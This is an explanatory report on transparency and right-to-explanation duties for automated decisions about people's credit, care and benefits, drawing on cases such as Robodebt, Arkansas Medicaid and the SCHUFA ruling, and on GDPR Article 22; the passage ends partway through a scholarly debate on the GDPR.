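# Transparency requirements for AI decisions that affect people's well-being

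## What it means for an AI decision about a person to be transparent

Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers and public agencies use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a benefit, or how many hours of home care a person receives. Such a decision is transparent to the extent that people outside the organisation can find out that a model played a part in it, how the model works, why it gave this result for this person, and how often its results are wrong. A transparent decision can still be wrong or unfair. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page by the US digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, treats transparency, due process and assessments of a system's impact as only the first steps in limiting harm.

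In this report, the affected person is the individual the decision is about, whom statutes may call a "data subject", "consumer" or "applicant". The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions about people, and the developer is the organisation that built the system. These are often separate companies, so a deployer that has to explain a decision may not have the information it needs. A significant decision is one that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusal of credit, work, housing, benefits or care.

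### One decision, step by step

Take an invented lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 500 + 4 × income − 2 × debt ratio − 40 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of euros, and the debt ratio is a person's debts as a percentage of their income. The lender approves anyone who scores 600 or more. An applicant has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 40 and one missed payment. The score is 500 + 120 − 80 − 40 = 500, 100 points short, so the lender refuses the loan.

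The process starts with data from the application form and perhaps a file bought from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people pay their debts. Someone then turns those records into features, which are the pieces of information about a person that a model uses. Here there are three. This step involves choices, such as whether a phone bill paid five weeks late counts as a missed payment, and whether to use last year's income or this month's. A mistake in the record affects the score, but it may not change the result. If the missed payment belonged to a stranger with the same name, the corrected score would be 540, which would still mean a refusal.

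The model combines the features into a score. Once the developer has chosen what the score should predict, such as default within two years, software usually fits numbers like 4, 2 and 40 to the histories of past borrowers. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. The threshold is a business decision, and the lender can move it without changing the model. With a threshold of 500, the same applicant would get the loan with the same score.

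There may be a human step between the threshold and the letter. A loan officer might read the file, ring the applicant and overrule the score, or might just click "confirm" two hundred times a day. Many legal duties apply only to solely automated decisions, in which no human meaningfully weighs the outcome. In *Minding the machine*, an early legal analysis of the European rules, Bygrave (2000) argued that a decision formally ascribed to a person still counts as automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before adopting it. The last step is the outcome, which may be a refusal, a smaller loan or a higher price.

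Real models are rarely as simple as the lender's formula. They may use hundreds of features, and the effect of one often depends on the values of the others, so an extra thousand euros of income does not add a fixed number of points. The lender's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Anyone can work out what produced the refusal, and can therefore check whether an explanation is faithful, that is, whether it reports what actually produced the decision and not just a plausible reason. Nobody can check a complex model's explanations this way, and the deployer usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the fact. If a style of explanation misleads people about the lender's formula, there is little reason to trust it for a complex model.

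### What keeps the steps out of sight

Deployers or developers deliberately hide some steps. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the two usual justifications: that people would game a system they understood, and that its design is a trade secret. Their example is New York City's school admissions lottery, which matches pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers. The city does not disclose the process to parents, and officials have cited both justifications.

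Cofone and Strandburg accept the worry about gaming only when four conditions hold together. The system's measure must be loose enough to leave room for manipulation; the disclosure must concern something people can change; the change must be worth the effort and expense; and it must raise the score without making the person more deserving of the good result. For the lender's formula, these conditions rule out much of this worry. An applicant who pays off debt to lower the ratio improves the score but also becomes a safer borrower, which is what the lender wanted. Nobody can go back and make a payment they missed. An applicant who moves a debt into a cousin's name for the week of the application is gaming the formula, and the lender could reasonably withhold the details that make this possible.

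They argue that the only relevant public benefit of trade secrecy is the incentive to innovate. That benefit is absent when an agency builds its own system with public money, and weak when a contract has already paid a supplier for a bespoke design. The benefit is more plausible for a commercial product sold to many lenders. They concede that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best available. Their argument gives good grounds for making deployers justify secrecy case by case, but it does not measure how many deployers' claims to need secrecy are false.

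Complexity is a different obstacle, since a deployer could disclose every number in a large model and the reader still wouldn't understand it. But complexity affects less of the process than people tend to assume. It obscures how the model turns features into a score, but the data sources, the outcome the developer chose to predict and the error rates can be explained in plain words however complex the model is. The threshold is a single number, so if nobody outside the lender knows it, the lender has chosen not to disclose it.

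Some people never learn that a system was involved in a decision about them. A refusal letter may carry an officer's name and mention no score, or the applicant may not know that a credit bureau's file contributed to the decision. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, most people in Europe who discover such a decision do so through the right of access, which lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. This helps only those who already suspect enough to ask. Even the outcome can be invisible, as when an employer's software never shows a job advertisement to someone who would have applied.

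### Four things a deployer can disclose

Cofone and Strandburg object to treating disclosure as all or nothing, because it matters which information goes to whom, when and on what legal basis. For decisions about individuals, it helps to distinguish four things that can be disclosed.

The most basic fact to disclose is that the deployer uses an AI system at all. A notice is a statement of this fact, given to people in general or before a decision. The lender's notice might be one line on the application form.

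A general account of how the system works tells the person more. The fullest account would give the formula and the threshold, but more often it is a coarse description, such as "we consider your income, your debts and your payment history".

An individual explanation gives the reasons for one decision about one person. For the refused applicant, it would start with the score of 500, the 600 required and the three figures that account for the gap. This model is simple enough that a full general explanation already contains the individual one, because an applicant who has the formula can calculate their own score. But a person can know a great deal about how a complex model works and still have no idea why it turned them down.

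The last thing to make transparent is how often the system errs, and for whom. A lender can refuse someone who would have repaid, or approve someone who then defaults. Suppose it wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 reliable payers from one part of a city and 30 in every 100 from another. Each refused applicant could receive an accurate individual explanation without learning of this difference. Cofone and Strandburg recall Amazon's CV-screening model, which systematically disadvantaged women. That pattern would have been hard to detect from the reasons for a single rejection.

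Cofone and Strandburg want deployers of important systems to publish these error rates, broken down by group, as a first step, because the figures don't help anyone game the system or reveal its design. If the figures showed a bad pattern, the deployer would have to justify itself or disclose more. Error rates are hard to calculate in practice because they require a record of the correct outcomes. A lender sees whether the people it approved repaid, but never learns whether the people it refused would have, so it can only estimate its rate of wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg reply that deployers should publish the estimate and the method behind it, that the share of each group getting a yes or a no can be observed in any case, and that having no error figures at all is itself a cause for concern.

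Who can use each object varies a good deal. The possible users are the affected person, the reviewer, the regulator, and the public, including journalists and researchers. The reviewer is anyone who can look at the case again and change the result, whether a senior officer, an appeal body or a court.

| What the deployer discloses | Affected person | Reviewer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
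| That it uses a system | Learns that there is something to ask about | Knows to look for a score behind the file | Can find systems to inspect | Can debate whether to use one at all |
| How the system works in general | Can see which facts count and check those records | Can compare the case with the rule | Can look for unlawful or irrelevant features | Can judge the policy, if the account is in plain words |
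| Why this decision came out as it did | Can correct a fact, contest the result or plan a new application | Can test the reasons and reverse the decision | Can sample explanations for accuracy | Has little use for it, and the details are private |
| How often the system errs, and for whom | Learns little about their own case, but may gain support for a discrimination complaint | Knows how far to trust a score | Can spot groups that the system treats badly | Can press for a better system |

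The same document seldom serves different audiences well. Cofone and Strandburg note that redacted source code is harmless to publish but nearly useless to most of the public, while an auditor needs code and data that a deployer may have good reason not to publish. They suggest independent auditors, expert agencies and court orders that limit who may see the material. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public registers of algorithms, also finds that uniform disclosure poorly serves such varied readers. It points to third parties acting for affected people, who can connect the experience of being harmed by a system with the technical skill needed to analyze it. These third parties have their own interests, most obviously when a lender pays its own auditor, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds the work.

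### Where the duties began

The oldest of these duties come from American consumer credit. The U.S. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to address the problem of people being turned down because of a file they had never seen. Anyone who refused a person credit, insurance or a job wholly or partly because of a credit bureau's report had to tell the person so and give the bureau's name and address. They did not have to give reasons, but the person then knew which bureau to contact and had a right to dispute what was in the file.

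The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* gave lenders 30 days to tell applicants their decision and introduced a right to a statement of reasons for applicants who were refused. The statement was valid only if it contained "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Lenders could send it unasked or tell applicants that they could request it. The clause originated in the Senate, and the House bill had no equivalent.

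The main purpose of requiring lenders to give reasons was to support a ban on discrimination, which the 1976 act extended from sex and marital status to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. In a memo in the White House's file on the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the health department's consumer office argued that lenders who must explain themselves have an incentive to use only relevant criteria, and that applicants who know the reasons can more easily check the credit bureau's file for errors. The office answered complaints in Congress about the cost by noting that lenders already had to send notices under the 1970 act, so adding a few lines would cost next to nothing. The 1976 act already covered scoring formulas, allowing an "empirically derived credit system" to take age into account if the system was statistically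 sound and did not count old age against anyone. This required accuracy but gave applicants no right to see error rates.

France's rules began with computing rather than credit. The law of 6 January 1978, whose final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile when judging behaviour, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Everyone gained the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them. A new data protection commission had to keep a public list of automated processing operations, with the purpose of each and the kinds of data it involved.

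Few countries copied the French rule until the European Union's data protection directive (1995) spread it across the continent. The directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates them, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. It also added a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" and a register that anyone could inspect. A deployer could cite trade secrets to withhold some information from a person, but not all of it. Bygrave quotes the European Commission as worrying, while it drafted the rule, that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" alone and that officials would defer to a computer's result because it looked objective.

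Bygrave also reasoned that the right to know the logic would require organisations to document at least which categories of data a system used and what part each played, because an organisation cannot communicate what it does not understand. On Bygrave's reading, a person who successfully invoked the right to object could make the organisation review its criteria critically, but could not make it change them. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, carried the rule on automated decisions forward as Article 22.

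## Deciding what an explanation is for

The early laws required explanations for particular purposes, such as exposing discrimination or letting people contest a result. A deployer that has not decided what its explanation is for can easily write one that is accurate but useless to the person who receives it. In some of the best-known cases, public agencies in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands took income or care from people who could not find out why. Those people did not all need the same kind of explanation.

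### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for carers who help people wash, eat and get out of bed at home. In Arkansas, a nurse used to visit each person and judge how many hours of care they needed. From 2016 the nurse filled in a long questionnaire instead, and software used about 60 of the answers to put the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Of the about 8,000 people in the home care programme, thousands lost hours, though some gained. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

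When people asked why, the nurses could only say that the computer had set the hours. The reasons came out because Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help, sued the state. The contractor running the software had used a version that ignored diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly and gave hundreds of people the wrong hours. In May 2018 a state judge barred the agency from using the method because the agency had not properly announced the change beforehand. The agency brought in a different assessment in 2019.

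Idaho had made a similar change in 2011, with a new formula for the care budgets of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent. The state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it until the American Civil Liberties Union sued and a federal court ordered it to. Experts then found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its past records as faulty and fitted the formula to the small set that remained. In 2016 the court held that the formula was too unreliable to meet the constitutional guarantee of due process. The state settled the following year and agreed to develop a new method.

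In Arkansas, the software mishandled some people's conditions. A short list of the conditions it had counted could have exposed the mistake within days, and a quick correction would have prevented most of the harm to them. Other people were in the right group under the new rules but still had too little help, and an explanation would only have given them an accurate account of the cut. In Idaho, an individual explanation would not have revealed the fault, because the formula could be worthless even if the arithmetic was right for every person. Only someone who examined the data behind the formula could find the fault.

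### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose someone had no work for half the year and claimed benefits, then earned A$26,000 in the other half, and reported everything correctly. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so it looks as if they hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they were on benefits. The agency asked such people to prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips several years old, and claimed the money back if they could not. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful claims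 against about 433,000 people at more than A$1.7 billion. The government had collected about A$750 million of this.

The agency's letters did not clearly explain the averaging. People began comparing their letters online in late 2016, and campaigners, journalists and legal aid lawyers worked out and publicised the method. Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled against it in unpublished decisions that the agency did not appeal. The agency stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case. In 2023, after hearing from the families of people who had killed themselves, a royal commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

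Robodebt is the clearest case of a general explanation helping people. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, notes that after campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case. If the agency had printed the method on the first letter, many people with payslips to hand would never have paid. But the officials in charge already knew how the calculation worked, so explaining it to the public would have exposed the scheme without necessarily stopping it, whereas acting on the 2014 legal advice would have stopped it.

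### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. For more than a decade, until 2019, it often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small fault, such as a missing signature. It also treated many parents as fraudsters, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

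Some accounts of the affair overstate the algorithm's role. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error. One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but they saw no reasons for the scores. It was people who demanded repayment, though, and they had begun doing so before the model existed. They applied an all-or-nothing reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019.

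Parents could not learn what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, the national ombudsman, two journalists and a few members of parliament uncovered the facts over several years. An internal legal memo had warned in 2017 that the tax authority was in the wrong and should compensate parents, but parliament did not see it until 2020. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

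If officials had told parents that nationality had helped single them out, they would have had strong grounds for a complaint. A parent who knew which signature was missing could have supplied it. For many others, the true explanation was that the authority read the law as requiring full repayment. If they had heard this sooner, the scandal might have come out earlier, but they would still have owed the money until somebody changed the rule.

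### Justification, recourse, contestation and respect

The cases need explanations with different purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish justification, recourse and contestation, and say there may be other purposes. Respect for the person is the obvious one to add.

Justification concerns whether the deployer should use the system at all. The evidence for it covers everyone the system will affect, and includes how reliable the system is, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it predicts what the deployer cares about. Huang and Grote cite a health system that used patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, which underestimates the needs of very ill people who have had little spent on them. Because few affected people could check any of this, Huang and Grote put the burden on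 developers and deployers, with experts testing the system and the public receiving assurance that the tests took place and met a proper standard. Idaho's formula and the averaging in Robodebt were both failures of justification.

Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time, assuming the present one is correct. The invented lender could usefully tell the applicant it refused that an income of about €48,000 instead of €30,000, with the same debts, would bring approval. The higher income adds points directly and also lowers the debt ratio. Advice to be three years younger would be useless, even if accurate, because the applicant can't act on it. Huang and Grote call recourse a cooperative setting because the applicant trusts both the decision and the advice.

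Contestation means showing that the present decision is wrong and getting it reversed. The setting is adversarial, and the deployer may have reasons to hide its errors. Some writers treat correcting the record as a form of recourse, as in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of work by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano. Contestation and recourse are better kept separate, because advice to earn more puts the work on the applicant, which is the wrong answer if the lender has the wrong file. They also require different information. Contestation often depends on features such as race or age, which a recourse letter would leave out because a person can't change them.

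Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give an exact account of what "wrong" can mean here. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so in the plainest sense a refusal is wrong if this applicant would have repaid. But the lender cannot see the future and has to accept some risk. Let p(x) be the true chance that someone with features x repays, and let t be the lowest chance the lender accepts. On the facts it has chosen to consider, the lender should approve when

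p(x) > t

What it actually does is approve when

p̂(x̃) > t

where p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance and x̃ is the record in the lender's file. The applicant can attack the estimate or the record. They can also produce a fact that the features left out, such as a signed contract for a much better job, to show that they will repay even though people with the same features often do not.

All these challenges hold the deployer to its own standards. They would have been enough for someone in Arkansas with a miscoded illness, but not for a Dutch parent who objected to the standard itself and wanted it justified. Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they require only the former for contestation. It is sensible for a letter to an affected person to provide that much, since the person can seldom prove an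 error before a review. It is disputed how far statements of what would have changed the outcome can supply such evidence.

To contest a decision, people need to know the reason for a rule as well as how it works. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) make this case in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, since a person who knows that a test score counted against them may not know why anyone thought it relevant. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) go further in *All you need is…. justification*, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness and contestation better than transparency does. Relying on justification alone is risky, because a lender could soundly justify a refusal by the applicant's debts when their postcode had lowered the score. That justification would be false as an explanation, so a person who wants to contest the decision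 also needs a faithful account of how it was made.

Respect for the person is a harder purpose to define. Someone refused health cover because of an existing illness may be unable to change or contest anything. They still have an interest in a true answer, partly because they have to decide what to do next, and partly because a refusal without reasons treats them as an item to be processed. No one can test whether a letter conveyed respect as they can test whether it led to a successful appeal, so respect is a weak guide to what a letter should contain. It does rule out false or evasive letters, even when the truth would not change the decision.

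### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

An explanation can be useful without anyone having a right to it. Vredenburgh gives the most influential argument that people do have a moral right to one, regardless of the law. It builds on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits what those in power may do at their own discretion. A proposed limit qualifies as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, if it does so better than the alternatives, and if its burden is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

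Vredenburgh's argument appeals to an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. This includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning corresponds roughly to recourse, and holding decision-makers to account to contestation. The argument links the two, because it is rational to spend years qualifying for a mortgage only if you can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes in the decision corrected.

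Vredenburgh then argues that this interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as a welfare system or the credit market. Those at the top have authority over others but imperfect knowledge of their lives, so they can do harm by accident as well as by abuse. The institution's power over people who cannot leave is legitimate only if they have some way to follow the rules and correct errors. Vredenburgh's example is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can neither obey the law nor defend himself. The argument applies to opaque offices as well as opaque algorithms, since both threaten the same interest.

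Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. The test result was enough evidence for this family to act, but Vredenburgh says that most applicants whose fathers were not lawyers would not have complained, because a layperson can't easily tell that an employer has no good reason to use a particular feature. These applicants need to know the employer's reason for using it.

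Vredenburgh concludes from this that, for having a say and for holding people to account, the right covers the rule and the main reasons in favour of it. For planning, it covers the rule and what generally causes people to meet it, such as what tends to make borrowers repay. This information is about people in general and does not include how a model reached one applicant's result.

The hardest step is dealing with cost. A simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone, while one tailored to each person could cost deployers more than they can reasonably bear. Vredenburgh argues that deployers owe people a high-level description of the rules and free experts who can help them use it, much like the caseworkers of a traditional welfare office. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and could no longer ring a caseworker to ask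 which form was missing. Experts who see many cases can also spot patterns that people can't see from their own case alone. Higher stakes require more detail, and where a system distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out procedures that give them no chance to understand how to comply.

The argument is strong for Robodebt, where the rule itself was the error and one sentence describing it was enough to show that. It is weaker for the person in Arkansas with a miscoded illness, because an accurate high-level description of the care rules would not have revealed that the software broke them. The free expert has to find such errors by collecting cases and forcing the details out, much as Legal Aid did. Without the experts, many of the errors that hurt individuals most would go undetected under the right that Vredenburgh defends.

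### Other grounds for the same duty

Philosophers who agree that deployers owe explanations disagree about why, and the reason affects what deployers must provide. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that those who exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. On this view, power is legitimate only if it follows proper procedures and the people have authorised it, and the people must be able to tell whether both conditions hold. If a government followed every rule in secret, its citizens could not hold it to account or know whether it was treating them as equals.

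This duty requires the deployer to be able to explain its decisions on demand, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, and to keep a record of who had the authority for each choice. It does not require a letter for every decision. Lazar worries especially about contractors who adapt the law as they turn it into software. Arkansas is a good example, because a contractor's choice of version changed what sick people received and no one had authorised the change. Lazar's argument also supports the Dutch parents' complaint about the rule itself, which concerned every citizen. It is less useful to someone who just wants to know why they got 32 hours.

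Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that the duty arises earlier, when the decision-maker considers the case. The decision-maker owes the person proper consideration, which they say involves understanding the relevant facts and giving them due weight, and relying on an opaque system can breach this duty. The Dutch officials who received only a risk score, for example, could not weigh the reasons behind it. If they are right, the deployer has to understand its own decision before making it, and a well-written letter afterwards does not repair a failure to do so.

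Dishaw (2025), in *The right to justification*, also looks for something more basic than self-advocacy. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that decision, not just describing the system in general. This is more demanding than Vredenburgh's high-level rules and closer to what most people probably expect when they ask why. It is also more open to the objection that such reasons may not exist.

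### Objections to the right

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that human decision-making also has serious transparency problems. They suspect a double standard, and worry that people expect too much of machines because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. The objection has some force in the Arkansas case. Nurses had previously set hours of care by judgement, two nurses might have disagreed about the same person, and the state defended the software as more objective.

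The best reply is to accept the comparison and ask for more transparency from both people and AI systems. Vredenburgh's right to explanation already applies to human bureaucracies, and the law often requires officials and employers to give reasons. Lazar also notes that whoever controls a widely used system can affect far more decisions than any single official, so a mistake reaches more people before anyone notices it. And a nurse who makes a mistake can listen to the patient and reconsider on the spot. None of this shows that a deployer should replace a somewhat opaque model with equally opaque staff, and Zerilli and colleagues are right on that point.

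In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2024) raises different worries. Sometimes nobody can reliably identify which factors made a difference to a complex model's result. Sometimes people want to know what motivated the decision-maker, and a model has no motives. A right to such information would also subject banks, hospitals and public agencies to far more scrutiny than anyone applied to actuaries or bank managers. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead, so that a pattern of favouring the rich, for example, would be enough to justify action without an inquiry into its cause. Some writers reach a similar view about medicine, where doctors often rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

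Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a right to an explanation is, in most cases, superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its defenders want. They accept that an explanation is occasionally the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

Parts of this objection have good answers. A model has no motives, but the people who chose what it should predict, which features it could use and where to set the threshold had reasons and can state them. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect an organisation's reasons, but objects that organisations usually hide those too. They choose to do so, and a law can require them to disclose their reasons. This demand has some precedent, as American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusals since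 the 1970s.

Judging systems by their outcomes is the more serious proposal, and it would have worked well in some of these cases. Checking a few hundred Robodebt notices would have shown that many were wrong, and testing Idaho's formula would have shown that it was unfit for use, without anyone explaining a decision to a claimant. Judging by outcomes does much less for one person with a faulty record in a system that works well on average. Huang and Grote object that approaches of this kind leave out the individual's agency, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect autonomy. Nobody has a good count of the exceptional cases, because an error that only an explanation would reveal tends to go unrecorded when none is given. The critics have shown that an explanation is a poor substitute for testing a system, but not that testing can replace an explanation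 for the person whose case went wrong.

The objection that matters most in practice is that laypeople can't use the explanations they receive. Grote and Paulo (2025), in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation*, argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which one can't assume an ordinary applicant has. Huang and Grote describe their alternative as a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as they do for drugs.

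The Idaho case supports the view that laypeople struggle to judge models, because it took experts to find the fault in the formula. In Robodebt, however, anyone with irregular work could see what was wrong with dividing a year's pay by 26, and no expert knew better than the claimants when they had worked. Since laypeople are often excellent judges of the facts about themselves, a letter should state those facts where the person can check them. For help with judging the model, the best solution is the free expert Vredenburgh proposes. Huang and Grote also favour this, in the form of a caseworker who knows the system and what to ask it. The quality of this help depends on funding. If a deployer offers explanations without help, they will mostly benefit people who, like Behm, have a lawyer in the family.

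### What each purpose requires

Much of this debate relies on arguments about what people ought to need. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that research on explainable AI had not yet studied in depth what information people directly affected by algorithmic decisions need, and that explanations therefore rarely met their needs. The matches in the table are based on the arguments and cases above, so a deployer should check them with the people who will receive its letters.

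| Purpose | Question behind it | Information it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying the system | Should anyone use this system for these decisions? | The rule and the reasons for it, the legal authority, what the system predicts and from which data, its error rates by group, and who tested it | The reasons for one person's result |
| Recourse | What can I do to get a better decision next time? | The facts that counted and that the person can change, how much they would have to change, and whether the rules will stay the same long enough | Advice about things the person cannot change, or advice based on a wrong record |
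| Contestation | Is this decision wrong, and how can I show it? | The record the deployer used, what actually produced the result, the rule and its rationale, and how to submit missing facts and ask for a review | A plausible reason that did not produce the decision |
| Respect for the person | Did anyone properly consider my case? | A true and understandable account of this decision, even if nothing can change it, from someone who understands it and will answer questions | A standard letter that nobody at the organisation could explain |

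## Finding out which duties apply in the European Union

When a lender in the EU refuses someone a loan, that person may have several overlapping rights to an explanation, each with its own conditions. The usual starting point is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every EU country to companies and public bodies that handle personal data, whether or not they use AI. The AI Act also applies directly. Two newer directives, on consumer credit and platform work, take effect through national laws. A deployer needs to work out what kind of decision it made before it can tell which of these laws it has to satisfy.

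### Is the decision solely automated and significant?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The software's sophistication does not matter, so the invented lender's short formula can fall under Article 22 as easily as a neural network.

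A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the ban applies even if nobody invokes the article's right "not to be subject to" these decisions.

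Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the human did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers suspected of fraud, so the decisions still counted as automated. In draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority similarly required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

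If a reviewer weighs each case, the decision falls outside Article 22 and probably outside the GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions. The person affected can still see their data and have mistakes corrected. But a lender whose loan officer weighs each application may owe less of an explanation under the GDPR than one that leaves everything to software, a gap that the newer laws partly close.

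### When another company makes the score

Many deployers buy their scores from a credit bureau. The bureau can then say that it made no decision, and the deployer can say that it doesn't know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving a SCHUFA score. When OQ asked SCHUFA for the reasons, it disclosed the score and an outline of its method. It withheld the data items and their weights as trade secrets, and said that the lender had made the decision.

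*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes how a court in Wiesbaden asked whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a credit bureau passes a probability score to a third party. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the person would have no one to ask for information about the score, since the lender usually doesn't have it and the bureau would have no duty to give it.

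The ruling means that a bureau may need its own legal basis for scoring people. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a 2025 case in Austria. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the contract and then rejected the application about a minute later. The supplier had used a score from the bureau KSV1870, and the Austrian data protection authority found that no human was involved. The bureau had no contract with the consumer, no law authorising the decision and no consent, so the authority banned it from scoring the consumer for such decisions without consent. The supplier could rely on the contract exception, but the authority reprimanded it for explaining too little. The redacted decision, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), also records that the bureau never told the consumer about the automated decision-making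 or gave understandable information about its logic.

German courts have differed on how to show that a lender relied heavily on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for a score bases its decision largely on it, unless someone proves otherwise. Two months later, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the appeal court OLG Nürnberg required more than the possibility that the score had an influence. These positions can be reconciled, but they assume different things about who should have to produce the evidence. The Bayreuth presumption suits the situation better, because an affected person cannot see how a bank uses the scores it buys.

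### What the deployer must tell people

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what an organisation must tell a person about a solely automated decision. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau. Both require it to provide the information without being asked. Under Article 15, the person can ask at any time, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. In each case it must disclose that automated decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. The regulation requires this "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so the duty arguably sometimes applies to other decisions too.

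Scholars disagreed for years about whether "meaningful information about the logic" included the reasons for an individual decision. Goodman and Flaxman (2017) predicted in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR creates no such right. They pointed out that the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, and that lawmakers had dropped it from the binding text during negotiations. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 generally apply before the organisation makes a decision, so the information can only concern the system in general. Because Article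 15 uses the same words, they thought it required only the same general information.

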